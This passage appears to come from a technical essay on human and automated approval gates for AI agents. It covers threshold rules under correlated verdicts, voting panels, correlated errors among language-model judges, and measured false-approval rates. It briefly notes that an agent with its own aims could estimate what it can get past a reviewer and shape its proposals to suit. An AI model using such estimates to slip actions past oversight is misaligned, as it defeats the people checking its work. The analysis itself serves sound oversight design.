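$$X \ge V + \frac{1-q}{q}\,(V - V^-).$$

This threshold has the same form as the one for slow verdicts, but the remaining candidates are worth less after a refusal because the reviewer is less likely to approve them, not because some have expired. In the example with doubling values, $V = 1$ and $V^- = 0$ at every step before the last, so the threshold is $1/q$. This equals the current action's value, which is why the agent can't gain by being more or less selective.

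### Asking without committing

When verdicts are correlated, an agent can gain by learning the current verdict before it submits again, whereas it gained nothing when verdicts were immediate and independent. Suppose the agent can take a safe offer worth 4 now or wait for a last offer worth 10 from a new supplier, with the same reviewer as before. With no further information, the last offer has a 50% chance of approval, so waiting is worth 5 and the agent should wait. Now suppose it can first ask the reviewer whether she would approve a different new supplier. If she would, the last offer's chance of approval rises to 68%, and waiting is worth 6.8. If she wouldn't, waiting is worth only 3.2, so the agent takes the safe offer. The two answers are equally likely, so the agent expects 5.4 on average, 0.4 more than without asking.

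Letting an agent ask the reviewer about an action without submitting it could therefore help, although each question takes up some of the reviewer's time. Giving a reason for a refusal may help even more. Without one, the agent can't tell whether the reviewer objects to new suppliers in general or to this supplier's price, and what it should submit next depends on which it is.

Within one decision, the agent can learn only from refusals, since an approval ends the search. A session with many decisions gives it approvals to learn from as well. Each approval multiplies the odds of leniency by four, so after three approvals and no refusals they are 64 to 1. (An agent with aims of its own could use the same estimate to work out what it can get past the reviewer.)

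### Kinds of dependence that leave a guarantee

The earlier proof of the one-half guarantee uses independence in one step. The agent gains the extra value of a late action only if it is still searching when that action comes up, and under independence this is equally likely whether or not the action is acceptable. In the example with doubling values, a late action is acceptable only if all the earlier ones were, so an agent that has been submitting every action will already have stopped.

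Many results on this question come from the classical setting, where a chooser sees each acceptable value directly. The reduction lemma no longer connects that setting to an approval gate, because the classical chooser can learn from the verdicts on actions it passes over and the agent can't. But a guarantee for a threshold fixed in advance still applies to the gate, because an agent that submits every action above the threshold ends up with the first acceptable action above it, just as the chooser does.

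**Negative dependence.** If a refusal makes later approvals more likely, the agent is more likely to still be searching when a good action comes up, and the proof still works. Suppose a team has two maintenance windows, each worth 10 to the agent, and the reviewer needs to keep one free. The agent doesn't know which, so each window has a 50% chance of approval. By submitting both in turn, the agent always gets 10. It would average 7.5 if the verdicts were independent, and 5 if the reviewer gave the same answer to both. Immorlica, Singla and Waggoner (2020), in *Prophet Inequalities with Linear Correlations and Augmentations*, note that a fixed threshold keeps its guarantee of one half when the values are negatively associated, a precise form of this condition.

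**Dependence on only a few other actions.** Correa, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities*, let an action depend in any way at all on up to $\Delta$ others, and guarantee

$$\frac{1}{3(\Delta+1)}$$

of the prophet's expected value. Their method sorts the actions into at most $\Delta+1$ groups so that no two actions in a group depend on each other. The agent picks a group at random, ignores all the other actions, and has at least a $1/(\Delta+1)$ chance of having picked the group with the prophet's action.

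Any two actions in the group are independent, though three or more together might not be. A fixed threshold still gets the agent at least a third of the group's best value. If the threshold $T$ is set so that the average number of acceptable actions worth at least $T$ is one half, there is at least a one-in-three chance that such an action exists, so the agent gets at least $T/3$ on average. The agent also reaches any given action at least half the time, even when that action is acceptable, so it collects at least half of the total excess above $T$. The prophet can't expect more than $T$ plus that total. Correa and colleagues cite work by Caragiannis and colleagues that improves the third to about 0.414.

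Suppose ten offers come from five suppliers, two from each, and the reviewer judges each supplier separately. Then $\Delta = 1$ and the guarantee is one sixth. The agent can do better here by keeping one randomly chosen offer from each supplier. The five offers it keeps are independent, so the classical one-half guarantee applies to them, which gives one quarter overall.

This kind of result is useful when a policy covers a few actions at a time. But a reviewer's general strictness affects every action, so $\Delta$ is $n-1$ and the formula gives $1/(3n)$, which is worse than the trivial $1/n$.

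Immorlica and colleagues study options whose values are weighted sums of shared, independent features, with known weights. In their hiring example, an employer can tell how much she likes a candidate but not how much of that is due to the candidate's degree, previous job or personality. An approval gate has this structure if the reviewer can strike out parts of a proposal, the same parts appear in several proposals, and the agent can withdraw a proposal after seeing what is left of it.

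The guarantee shrinks in proportion to the number of features per option or the number of options per feature, whichever is smaller, and no rule can do better by more than a constant factor. But a single threshold can fail badly even if both numbers are two. Suppose the features are independent, and feature $i$ is worth $100^i$ with probability $1/100^i$ and otherwise nothing. Option $i$ is worth feature $i$ plus 1% of feature $i+1$. If the first option is worth 100, the first feature is almost certainly present. But the 100 could also be 1% of the second feature, in which case the next option will be worth 10,000. Any threshold low enough to accept the 100 in the first case also accepts it in the second, and misses the 10,000. The same problem recurs at each larger value, so any single threshold earns about 1 while the prophet earns about $n$.

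An agent that ignores every second option earns about $n/2$ here, because neighbouring options no longer interfere. Immorlica and colleagues' general method also commits in advance to a subset of the options, usually chosen at random, and applies a threshold to that subset. It treats the independent part of each option's value as the real value and everything else as a bonus. A threshold of half the prophet's average keeps its guarantee whatever the bonuses are, but a threshold set at the median of the best value can lose it. If each option is almost always worth nothing, that median is zero, and a tiny bonus on the first option is enough to make the agent take it and stop.

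Correa and colleagues consider two simpler cases, in which one unknown quantity is either added to every option's value or multiplies it. When it is added, they show that a chooser who sets a single threshold, and takes the last option if nothing clears it, can get at least 0.41 of the prophet's expected value. No rule of this type can guarantee 0.475, and they leave open whether some other rule can reach one half. The result doesn't carry over to a gate where the reviewer might refuse the last option, because it relies on the chooser always being able to secure the shared amount by taking that option.

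In the second case, the unknown quantity multiplies every value, as an exchange rate might, and no rule can then guarantee more than $1/n$. The proof uses a range of possible multipliers so wide that the chooser learns almost nothing from the absolute size of a value and has to rely on the ratios between values. It also arranges the options to make nearly every one look like a jump to the top, so the ratios carry almost no information about which option is best. The chooser therefore cannot estimate the multiplier from the first few options and then proceed as usual.

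### How many types of reviewer there might be

The strict-or-lenient example has two possible reviewers, and the example with doubling values has $n$, one for each place where the approvals could stop. AmaniHamedani and colleagues study the general problem. In their model, one of $K$ "worlds" is drawn with known probabilities, the chooser isn't told which, and the values are independent within each world. At an approval gate, a world can be a type of reviewer.

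With $K$ types of reviewer, a fixed threshold guarantees at least $1/(2K)$ of the prophet's expected value. The agent picks the type that contributes most to the prophet's average, weighting each type by its probability, and uses the standard threshold that guarantees half the prophet's value for that type alone. The chosen type accounts for at least $1/K$ of the prophet's average, and the agent gets at least half of that.

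A slight variation on the example with doubling values proves that no rule can guarantee more than $1/K$. With two types of reviewer, the best possible guarantee is therefore between one quarter and one half, however many actions there are. This gives designers a reason to keep reviewers consistent, since written criteria that leave only a few plausible types of reviewer limit the damage from correlation even when the sequence of actions is long.

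### Rules that learn

A fixed threshold can waste a lot of information. AmaniHamedani and colleagues illustrate this with two worlds and three options. With one choice of numbers, each option in the ordinary world has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. One time in 10,000, the world is exceptional, and each option has a 1% chance of being worth a million and is otherwise worth 100.

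If the first option is worth nothing, the world must be ordinary, and the chooser should accept an option worth 100 if one comes up. If the first option is worth 100, the world is still probably ordinary, but the chance that it is exceptional rises to about 1%, which is high enough to justify waiting for the million. A chooser who follows this reasoning averages 4.96, compared with 3.99 for the best rule that ignores earlier options and 5.95 for the prophet. With more worlds, the gap between rules that use earlier options and rules that ignore them can be arbitrarily large.

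The best learning rule is hard to compute because it may depend on everything the chooser has seen, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. AmaniHamedani and colleagues show how to get as close to the best rule as desired in nearly polynomial time. They start with any rule that guarantees a fraction $\alpha$ of the prophet's expected value. With probability $1/(1+\ln(1/\alpha))$, the chooser follows that rule. Otherwise, it calculates an upper limit on what it could expect given everything seen so far, and takes the first option worth at least a randomly chosen fraction of that limit.

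This mixture gets at least $1/(1+\ln(1/\alpha))$ of what the best learning rule gets. Starting from the secretary rule's $1/e$, or 0.37, one round raises the guaranteed fraction to 0.5. Repeating the method with a tighter upper limit raises it to 0.59 after the second round, and it approaches 1 with further rounds.

At a gate, the agent would have to modify this method, because it sees a verdict only if it submits the action. But some gates are simple enough that the agent doesn't need an approximation. In the strict-or-lenient example, its estimate depends only on how many new suppliers the reviewer has refused. For a sequence of $n$ offers with known values, the agent can find the best rule by filling in a table with one entry for each combination of position and number of refusals.

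Learning does much less to improve the guarantee against the prophet. Suppose all the options within each world have the same distribution. If the chooser knows which world it is in, it can guarantee about 0.745 of the prophet's expected value. If there are $K$ possible worlds, AmaniHamedani and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than $1/e$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. The secretary rule already guarantees $1/e$ with no information about the distributions. When $K$ is large, knowing the possible distributions and their exact probabilities therefore improves the worst-case guarantee very little. This limit also applies to approval gates, since it holds even if the reviewer approves everything.

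## Using several reviewers

A designer who is worried about false approvals can have several people or models judge each submission. The gate then needs a voting rule. It could run an action if any one reviewer approves it, if a majority does, or only if all of them do. How well each rule works depends on how often the reviewers make the same mistake about the same action. (This is separate from whether the verdict on one submission predicts the verdict on the next.)

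### Three voting rules

Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each approves a good action with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.4. All three approve a good action with probability $0.95^3 = 0.857$ and a bad one with probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$. If each reviewer approves an action with probability $p$, at least one approves it with probability $1-(1-p)^3$, and a majority approves it with probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$.

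Now suppose the three reviewers share a single verdict 40% of the time, perhaps because they all rely on the agent's own summary, and otherwise judge independently. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but a panel that must be unanimous approves a good action with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.857 = 0.894, and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.064 = 0.198.

| Rule | Good actions approved, independent | Bad actions approved, independent | Good actions approved, 40% shared | Bad actions approved, 40% shared |
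|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.950 | 0.400 | 0.950 | 0.400 |
| Any one of three | over 0.999 | 0.784 | 0.980 | 0.630 |
| Majority of three | 0.993 | 0.352 | 0.976 | 0.371 |
| All three | 0.857 | 0.064 | 0.894 | 0.198 |

Requiring unanimous approval stops the most bad actions whether or not reviewers share their verdicts, but sharing triples the number that get through. If one submission in ten is bad, bad actions make up 4.5% of what a single reviewer approves, 0.8% of what three reviewers approve unanimously when they judge independently, and 2.4% when they share verdicts. A majority vote hardly helps, because each reviewer is only slightly better than a coin toss at recognising a bad action.

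Requiring unanimity also makes good actions less likely to be accepted, but an agent that can try again loses less than the drop suggests. In the earlier example of three uniform values, with immediate verdicts and only good actions, replacing one reviewer with three independent ones lowers the agent's expected value by about 5%, from 0.680 to 0.648.

The voting rule affects the delay too. Suppose three reviewers work in parallel and each takes ten minutes on average, with exponentially distributed times. A unanimous approval takes 18 minutes on average, because the gate has to wait for the slowest reviewer. A refusal of a good action takes just under ten, if the gate stops at the first "no". In the delay model, an approved action keeps its full value, so the agent loses other options only when a refusal is slow. If any one reviewer can approve an action, approvals are faster but refusals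 are slower, because the gate has to wait for all three to say no.

### Why the correlation alone is not enough

In the example with shared verdicts, the correlation between any two reviewers' verdicts on bad actions is 0.4. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a case in which each reviewer separately either follows an opinion leader, with probability $\pi$, or judges alone. If the leader is as accurate as the reviewers, the correlation is $\pi^2$, because the leader's influence makes two reviewers agree only when both follow the leader on the same action. With $\pi = 0.4$, the correlation is 0.16, and the panel unanimously approves 11% of bad actions instead of 20%.

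Even the exact correlation between reviewers doesn't determine how many bad actions the panel approves. If three reviewers each approve 40% of bad actions, and every pair has a correlation of 0.4, all three could approve anywhere from 11.2% to 25.6% of them. At the low end, no bad action gets exactly one approval, and at the high end none gets exactly two. A majority rule would approve 54.4% of bad actions at the low end and 25.6% at the high end, so it approves the most bad actions when a unanimity rule approves the fewest. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) credits Kaniovski with the point that the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies.

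### Condorcet's jury theorem

The idea that large panels are reliable goes back to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, an odd number of voters choose between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the votes are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1.

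The reviewers in the example recognise a bad action 60% of the time. If they vote independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three reviewers, 73% with nine and 98% with 101. This happens because the share of correct votes settles near 60% as the panel grows, and 60% is more than half. But if all the reviewers share one verdict 40% of the time, adding reviewers doesn't help in those cases, because the shared verdict is still right only 60% of the time. The majority can therefore be right at most 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 84% of the time, however large the panel.

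Keeping reviewers apart does not make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the votes of people who never communicate still have common causes, such as shared evidence or training. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors' votes often depend on the truth only through evidence they all see. If that evidence misleads one careful juror, it will probably mislead the others.

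The theorem may still fail when cases with clear evidence are considered separately from cases with misleading evidence. Votes may well be independent within each group, but reviewers may be wrong more often than right when the evidence misleads. Suppose half of all bad actions are obvious, and each reviewer approves 20% of them. The other half look harmless in the agent's summary, and each reviewer approves 60% of those. The average approval rate is still 40%. A majority of five approves about 37% of bad actions, slightly fewer than a single reviewer. But as the panel grows, the majority refuses nearly all the obvious ones and approves nearly all the harmless-looking ones, so the overall approval rate rises towards 50%, which is worse than a single reviewer.

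Requiring unanimous approval works better in this example. Three reviewers unanimously approve 11% of bad actions, and adding more reviewers lowers that figure. However, nine independent reviewers would unanimously approve only 63% of good actions.

### The effective number of votes

A standard formula from survey sampling converts a panel of correlated reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones. Record each reviewer's mistake as 1 and each correct verdict as 0. Suppose every reviewer's record has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\varphi$. The average over $k$ reviewers then has variance

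$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left(1 + (k-1)\varphi\right).$$

The average over $m$ independent reviewers has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$m = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches a ceiling of $1/\varphi$. With a correlation of 0.4, three reviewers count as 1.67 independent ones, and no number of reviewers can count as more than 2.5.

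In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models classified pairs of sentences, for instance by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and treated the most common human label as correct.

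On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models had 2.18 effective votes. Adding more similar models could raise that to at most about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. To estimate how accurate an independent panel would have been, Kohli measured each model's pattern of errors at three levels of difficulty, then simulated models with those patterns voting independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time.

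The best single model scored 71.8%, practically the same as the panel. It beat the panel on the other two datasets, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and its simulated independent version, with one exception. That method was unstable, closing more of the gap on one dataset but doing worse than a simple majority vote on another.

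Other panels of models have had similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts had about 2.6 effective votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimates ceilings of 1.4 to 2.0 effective votes for a pool of 13 models.

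### Are people more independent?

Kohli also reports that people had 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 effective votes on the three datasets, compared with 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 for the models. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels from the pool of 100 and treated the people who wrote them as interchangeable, instead of using panels of identifiable people. The formula gives average correlations between people of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. With nine people instead of ten, the effective votes would be 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9, so the slightly larger panel explains little of the difference.

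How Kohli defines a correct answer matters much more. If 80 of the 100 people fall for the same trap, their answer counts as correct and the 20 who noticed the trap count as wrong. A mistake that most people make can't appear as a human error, and a model that avoids it is marked down. Such mistakes are the most dangerous kind for a safety gate. Pooling the labels also hides any tendency of particular people to think alike, such as two engineers trained on the same team.

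The study is good evidence that using several models can be little better than using one, at least on classification tasks like these. It doesn't estimate how correlated human reviewers' judgments of agent actions would be. Its human participants labelled sentences rather than deciding whether to run a command after reading an agent's account of what it would do.

Radiology is closer to a safety gate, because two people often check the same image for something harmful. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, single readers detected 63.9% of cancers on average, and pairs who reached a consensus detected 68.6%. If the two readers' misses had been independent, and either reader could have referred a patient, pairs would have detected 87%. The second reading caught only about 13% of the cancers that the first had missed. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible in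 the images, in which case more readers would not have helped.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* found a larger benefit. A second reading raised detection from 87.8% to 94.8%, catching more than half of the cancers that a single reading would miss, and hardly increased false alarms. The value of a second human reviewer varies a lot between settings, so a designer shouldn't reuse a correlation from another field.

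Planted errors can be used to measure how much reviewers' mistakes overlap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slipping known-bad outputs into the approval stream to see whether reviewers catch them. If two reviewers judge the same 50 planted actions and each approves 20, they would both approve about 8 of the same actions if their mistakes were independent. If they both approve 15 of the same actions, their mistakes have a correlation of 0.58, and the two reviewers are equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones.

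### When reviewers hold out for something better

So far each reviewer's approval rates have stayed the same whatever the voting rule. But reviewers may refuse an acceptable action because they hope the agent will propose a better one, and how long they keep refusing depends on the voting rule. Economists study this as committee search. *Search by Committee* (Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman, 2007) models a group that sees one option at a time. Each member values the option differently, and the search ends when enough members vote to accept. The group cannot return to an option it has refused, and a later option is worth less than an equally good one now.

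Each member votes for an option if it is worth at least as much to them as the discounted value of continuing to search. A group member expects less from continuing than a lone searcher would, because the others may accept an option the member dislikes or reject one the member wants. Members therefore set lower standards than they would alone.

Take two reviewers whose values for each option are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let each round of waiting reduce value by 10%. If both must approve, and each uses threshold $z$, both approve an option with probability $(1-z)^2$, and it is then worth $(1+z)/2$ to each of them on average. The threshold solves

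$$z = 0.9\left[(1-z)^2\,\frac{1+z}{2} + \left(1-(1-z)^2\right)z\right],$$

which gives about 0.51. The table compares this with other rules, and with more patient reviewers who lose only 1% per round.

| Loss per round | Who must approve | Threshold | Options seen on average | Expected value to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A lone reviewer | 0.63 | 2.7 | 0.70 |
| 10% | Either of two | 0.55 | 1.4 | 0.61 |
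| 10% | Both of two | 0.51 | 4.2 | 0.57 |
| 1% | A lone reviewer | 0.87 | 7.6 | 0.88 |
| 1% | Either of two | 0.65 | 1.7 | 0.66 |
| 1% | Both of two | 0.75 | 16.3 | 0.76 |

When two reviewers must both approve an option, they search longer than a lone reviewer, even though each has lower standards, because the option has to satisfy both of them. When either can approve, they search for less time than a lone reviewer. Larger groups can search for more or less time. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues with a 20% loss per round, a lone searcher has a threshold of 0.5 and accepts half the options. Five members who need four votes lower their thresholds to 0.39, but the group accepts only 36% of options.

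More varied options always help a single searcher who can wait for a good one, but they can leave a group worse off. If an agent starts proposing bolder alternatives, a two-person veto may therefore work less well, even if the proposals are as good on average as before.

The table also shows that the best voting rule depends on patience. With a 10% loss per round, members do better if either can approve, and with a 1% loss they do better if both must. Albrecht and colleagues prove that, for a committee of any given size, unanimity is best if the members are patient enough, but the required patience grows quickly with the size of the committee. In *Bargaining over Randomly Generated Offers* (2004), Compte and Jehiel consider members who must agree on how to share a fixed surplus. Even with a loss of only 0.01% per round, unanimity wastes about 10% of the surplus with four members. By their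 formula, the waste is about 1% with two members and 30% with eight.

*On the Optimal Majority Rule* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) finds that an intermediate majority is best for large groups. In its example, an option's value to each member is the sum of a shared quality between −1 and 3 and a personal element between −1 and 1. If the members are very patient, simple majority rule gives each of them a value of about 3, and unanimity about 2. Requiring either a quarter or three quarters of the votes gives 2.5, because a quarter lets through too many poor options and three quarters makes the search too long.

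These results apply to a gate whose reviewers have different preferences, such as finance and engineering managers choosing a supplier. Reviewers who check only whether an action is safe have no reason to relax their standards just because others are voting. In the model, options come up at random, but an agent can learn what the group will accept and choose its proposals accordingly.

Reviewers may also put less effort into a decision when others share responsibility for it. *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees* tested three-person groups in a search game under three voting rules. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's description of the experiment, which involved 126 people, one of the researchers thinks that group members relied on each other to make smart decisions and cut corners themselves. If working in a group raised each reviewer's false-approval rate from 0.4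 to 0.6, three independent reviewers who must all approve an action would let through 22% of bad actions instead of 6%.

### Reducing shared mistakes

A designer can reduce shared mistakes by giving reviewers different information. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but consequential errors when they checked an agent's work in a standard display of its steps. Several reviewers using the same display would probably miss many of the same errors. Instead, one reviewer could read the proposed change, another could check the results of a trial run, and a third could compare the action with the user's original request without reading the agent's explanation.

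In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven language models vote on whether programs were correct, then replaced one vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Replacing a vote on the majority side raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. All of the gain came from the 16% of cases with a 4–3 split, since changing one vote can't overturn a larger majority. Replacing a randomly chosen vote also raised accuracy but did not measurably change the effective number of votes, so a designer who relied on that number would have missed the benefit.

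The tests were more accurate alone, at 87.6%, than as one vote among seven. The comparison favored them, because Shu counted a program as correct if it passed the full set of tests. Still, the benefit of a reliable check can be lost when reviewers outvote it, whereas if approval had to be unanimous, a failed test would block the action however many reviewers approved it. *JuryProbe* (2026) evaluates another arrangement for panels that check factual claims, in which a panel's approval is checked further against evidence if its members are at high risk of sharing the same mistake.

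Giving reviewers different roles can catch more bad actions even if each reviewer is no more accurate overall. Suppose half of all bad actions are security risks and half waste money, either of two reviewers can block an action, and their misses are independent within each kind. Two generalists who each catch 55% of both kinds catch 80% together. Two specialists who each catch 90% of their own kind and 20% of the other also average 55%, but together they catch 92% because each tends to catch what the other misses.

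In the lung-screening study *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists found 77.5% of the abnormalities when they worked alone and 90.8% when they could see marks made by specially trained radiographers. False alarms also rose, from 0.33 to 0.60 per case. A second reviewer can therefore help an approval gate catch more problems but also make it refuse more good actions.

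Finally, reviewers should record their verdicts before they discuss the action or see each other's votes. Otherwise a sensible reviewer may set aside a correct objection. The reviewers in the earlier example approve 95% of good actions and 40% of bad ones, and one submission in ten is bad. A reviewer who notices a problem should put the odds that the action is good at 9 × (0.05/0.6), or 0.75 to 1, and refuse it if it seems more likely bad than good. But if a colleague has already approved the action, the odds are multiplied by 0.95/0.4, which makes them about 1.8 to 1, and the same reviewer approves it. The second reviewer then approves every action the first has approved, so a gate that requires both approvals still lets through 40% of bad actions. If the second reviewer has to vote before seeing the first verdict, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the gate lets through 16%.

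## Measuring what the reviewer catches

The example panels in the last section assumed reviewers who approve 95% of good actions and 40% of bad ones. A designer needs real figures. Most gates record only the overall approval rate, which combines the two rates.

### Two rates instead of one

Call an action good if the reviewer should approve it and bad if not. Let $a$ be the probability that the reviewer approves a good action, and $b$ the probability of a false approval. If a share $q$ of submissions is good, the reviewer approves a fraction $qa + (1-q)b$ of everything, and the good share of the approved actions is

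$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}.$$

An approval multiplies the odds that an action is good by $a/b$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, approved actions are no better on average than submitted ones, no matter how many the reviewer refuses.

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching bad actions. Suppose 1% of submissions are bad. If she refuses all of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones, she approves 97.02% of submissions. If she approves all of the bad ones and refuses 3% of the good ones, she approves 97.03%.

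A low approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer catches dangerous actions either. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) scores automated approvers on dangerous coding tasks and on harmless "twins". One approver, TS-Guard, refused 39% of all commands and blocked at least one command in 87% of tasks. But it blocked the damaging command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, and its false-block rate on the twins was also 8.8%. On these figures, $a$ and $b$ are both about 0.91, so its approval is no evidence that a command is safe.

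Shifts in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents on GitHub. These reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. The changes did not get smaller, and approvals of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved.

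The two explanations have opposite implications for the share of approved changes that are bad. Suppose that at first $q = 0.3$, $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.1$. The reviewers approve 28% of changes, and a quarter of those are bad. If $b$ then rises to 0.3, they approve 42%, and half of those are bad. If instead the agents improve until $q$ is 0.53, the reviewers also approve 42%, but only about a ninth of those are bad.

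### Further attempts on one kind of task

Further attempts give the reviewer more chances to make a false approval, but they don't always make her approvals less reliable. Suppose every attempt is good with probability $q$, independently of earlier ones, and let $s = qa + (1-q)b$ be the chance that the reviewer approves an attempt. The agent reaches attempt $k$ with probability $(1-s)^{k-1}$, so the chance that a good action runs within $N$ attempts is

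$$qa\left[1 + (1-s) + \dots + (1-s)^{N-1}\right] = \frac{qa}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The chance that a bad action runs is the same expression with $(1-q)b$ in place of $qa$. Both chances grow by the same factor as the agent makes more attempts, so the share of approved actions that are good stays at $qa/s$. Iyengar (2026) proves this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* as a special case of a formula that also covers several agents working on the same task.

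With $q = 0.8$ and the reviewer from the last section, 90.5% of approved actions are good. If the agent gets one attempt, a good action runs 76% of the time and a bad one 8% of the time. With three attempts, these figures rise to 90% and 9.5%. More decisions end with an action running, so more end with a bad one, but 90.5% of the actions that run are still good.

If a good action is worth 1 and a bad one is worth $-C$, every attempt the agent reaches has the same expected value, $qa - C(1-q)b$. The agent should therefore have no limit on attempts if this value is positive, and should make no attempts if it is negative.

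### When harder tasks take more attempts

Real tasks differ in difficulty. The agent usually gets an easy task approved quickly, so the tasks that reach a third or fourth attempt are mostly hard ones, where more of its proposals are bad.

Computer scientists ran into this problem when they had language models generate many answers to a question and kept one that passed a check. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of this method assume an accurate checker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines what happens when the checker sometimes passes wrong answers. For each programming exercise in the study, a short set of tests served as the checker, and a much longer set showed whether a program was really correct.

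Their theoretical model divides tasks into easy and hard. In estimates based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. Each attempt fails the tests with probability 0.0975 on an easy task and 0.6525 on a hard one, so each failure multiplies the odds that the task is hard by 6.7.

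| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Correct share of programs that pass at this attempt | Wrong share of all programs passed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% | 21% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% | 24% |
| 4 | over 99% | 38% | 26% |

The checker is equally accurate at every attempt. Its approvals become less reliable only because the remaining tasks are harder.

There is now a best number of attempts even if attempts use no resources. Another attempt is worthwhile only if more than $C/(1+C)$ of the programs that would pass on that attempt are correct, where $C$ is the harm from a wrong program divided by the benefit of a correct one. If the harm equals the benefit, this threshold is 50%, and the agent should stop after two attempts. If the harm is two or four times the benefit, the agent should make one attempt. Above about five times, it should make none.

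Stroebl and colleagues also tested this by generating 200 programs per exercise, shuffling the order 1,000 times, and averaging the reward for each limit on attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five or fewer attempts for all four models. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with further attempts for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

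These limits don't transfer directly to an approval gate, because the models are now old and each attempt was made without using information from the previous failure. An agent that is told why each action was refused may improve its next attempt, which would justify allowing more attempts.

### A stronger agent can be harder to check

Iyengar compared 17 models on one of the same exercise sets and found that wrong programs from better models pass the tests more often. Only 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the short tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. So $b$ depends on both the reviewer and the agent, and a designer should measure it again whenever the agent changes.

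Stroebl and colleagues report that among programs that pass the checker, those from weaker models are more often wrong. This can be true even when the checker catches a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes, because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass. Then 17% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

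The rates also vary with the task. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language models checking answers approved fewer correct ones on harder problems, partly because they compared them with their own wrong answers. How often they rejected wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty. For such a checker, $a$ falls on hard tasks while $b$ does not, so its approvals are even weaker evidence of correctness there than in the table above, where both rates were fixed.

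How strict a checker should be depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Iyengar studied a coding agent whose patches were checked by a language model. With one attempt per issue, the check lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct patches and the agent couldn't try again. A strict check helped once the agent had four or more attempts. The share of issues solved doesn't penalize wrong patches, so this result doesn't justify removing a safety gate from an agent that gets only one attempt.

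### What people catch

The largest experiment on approval prompts is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

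The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, so $b$ was 0.864. The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused.

By these counts, the testers would have added little as a second check. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, about 5%. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. A gate that required both approvals would have let through 10.4% of the commands, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone.

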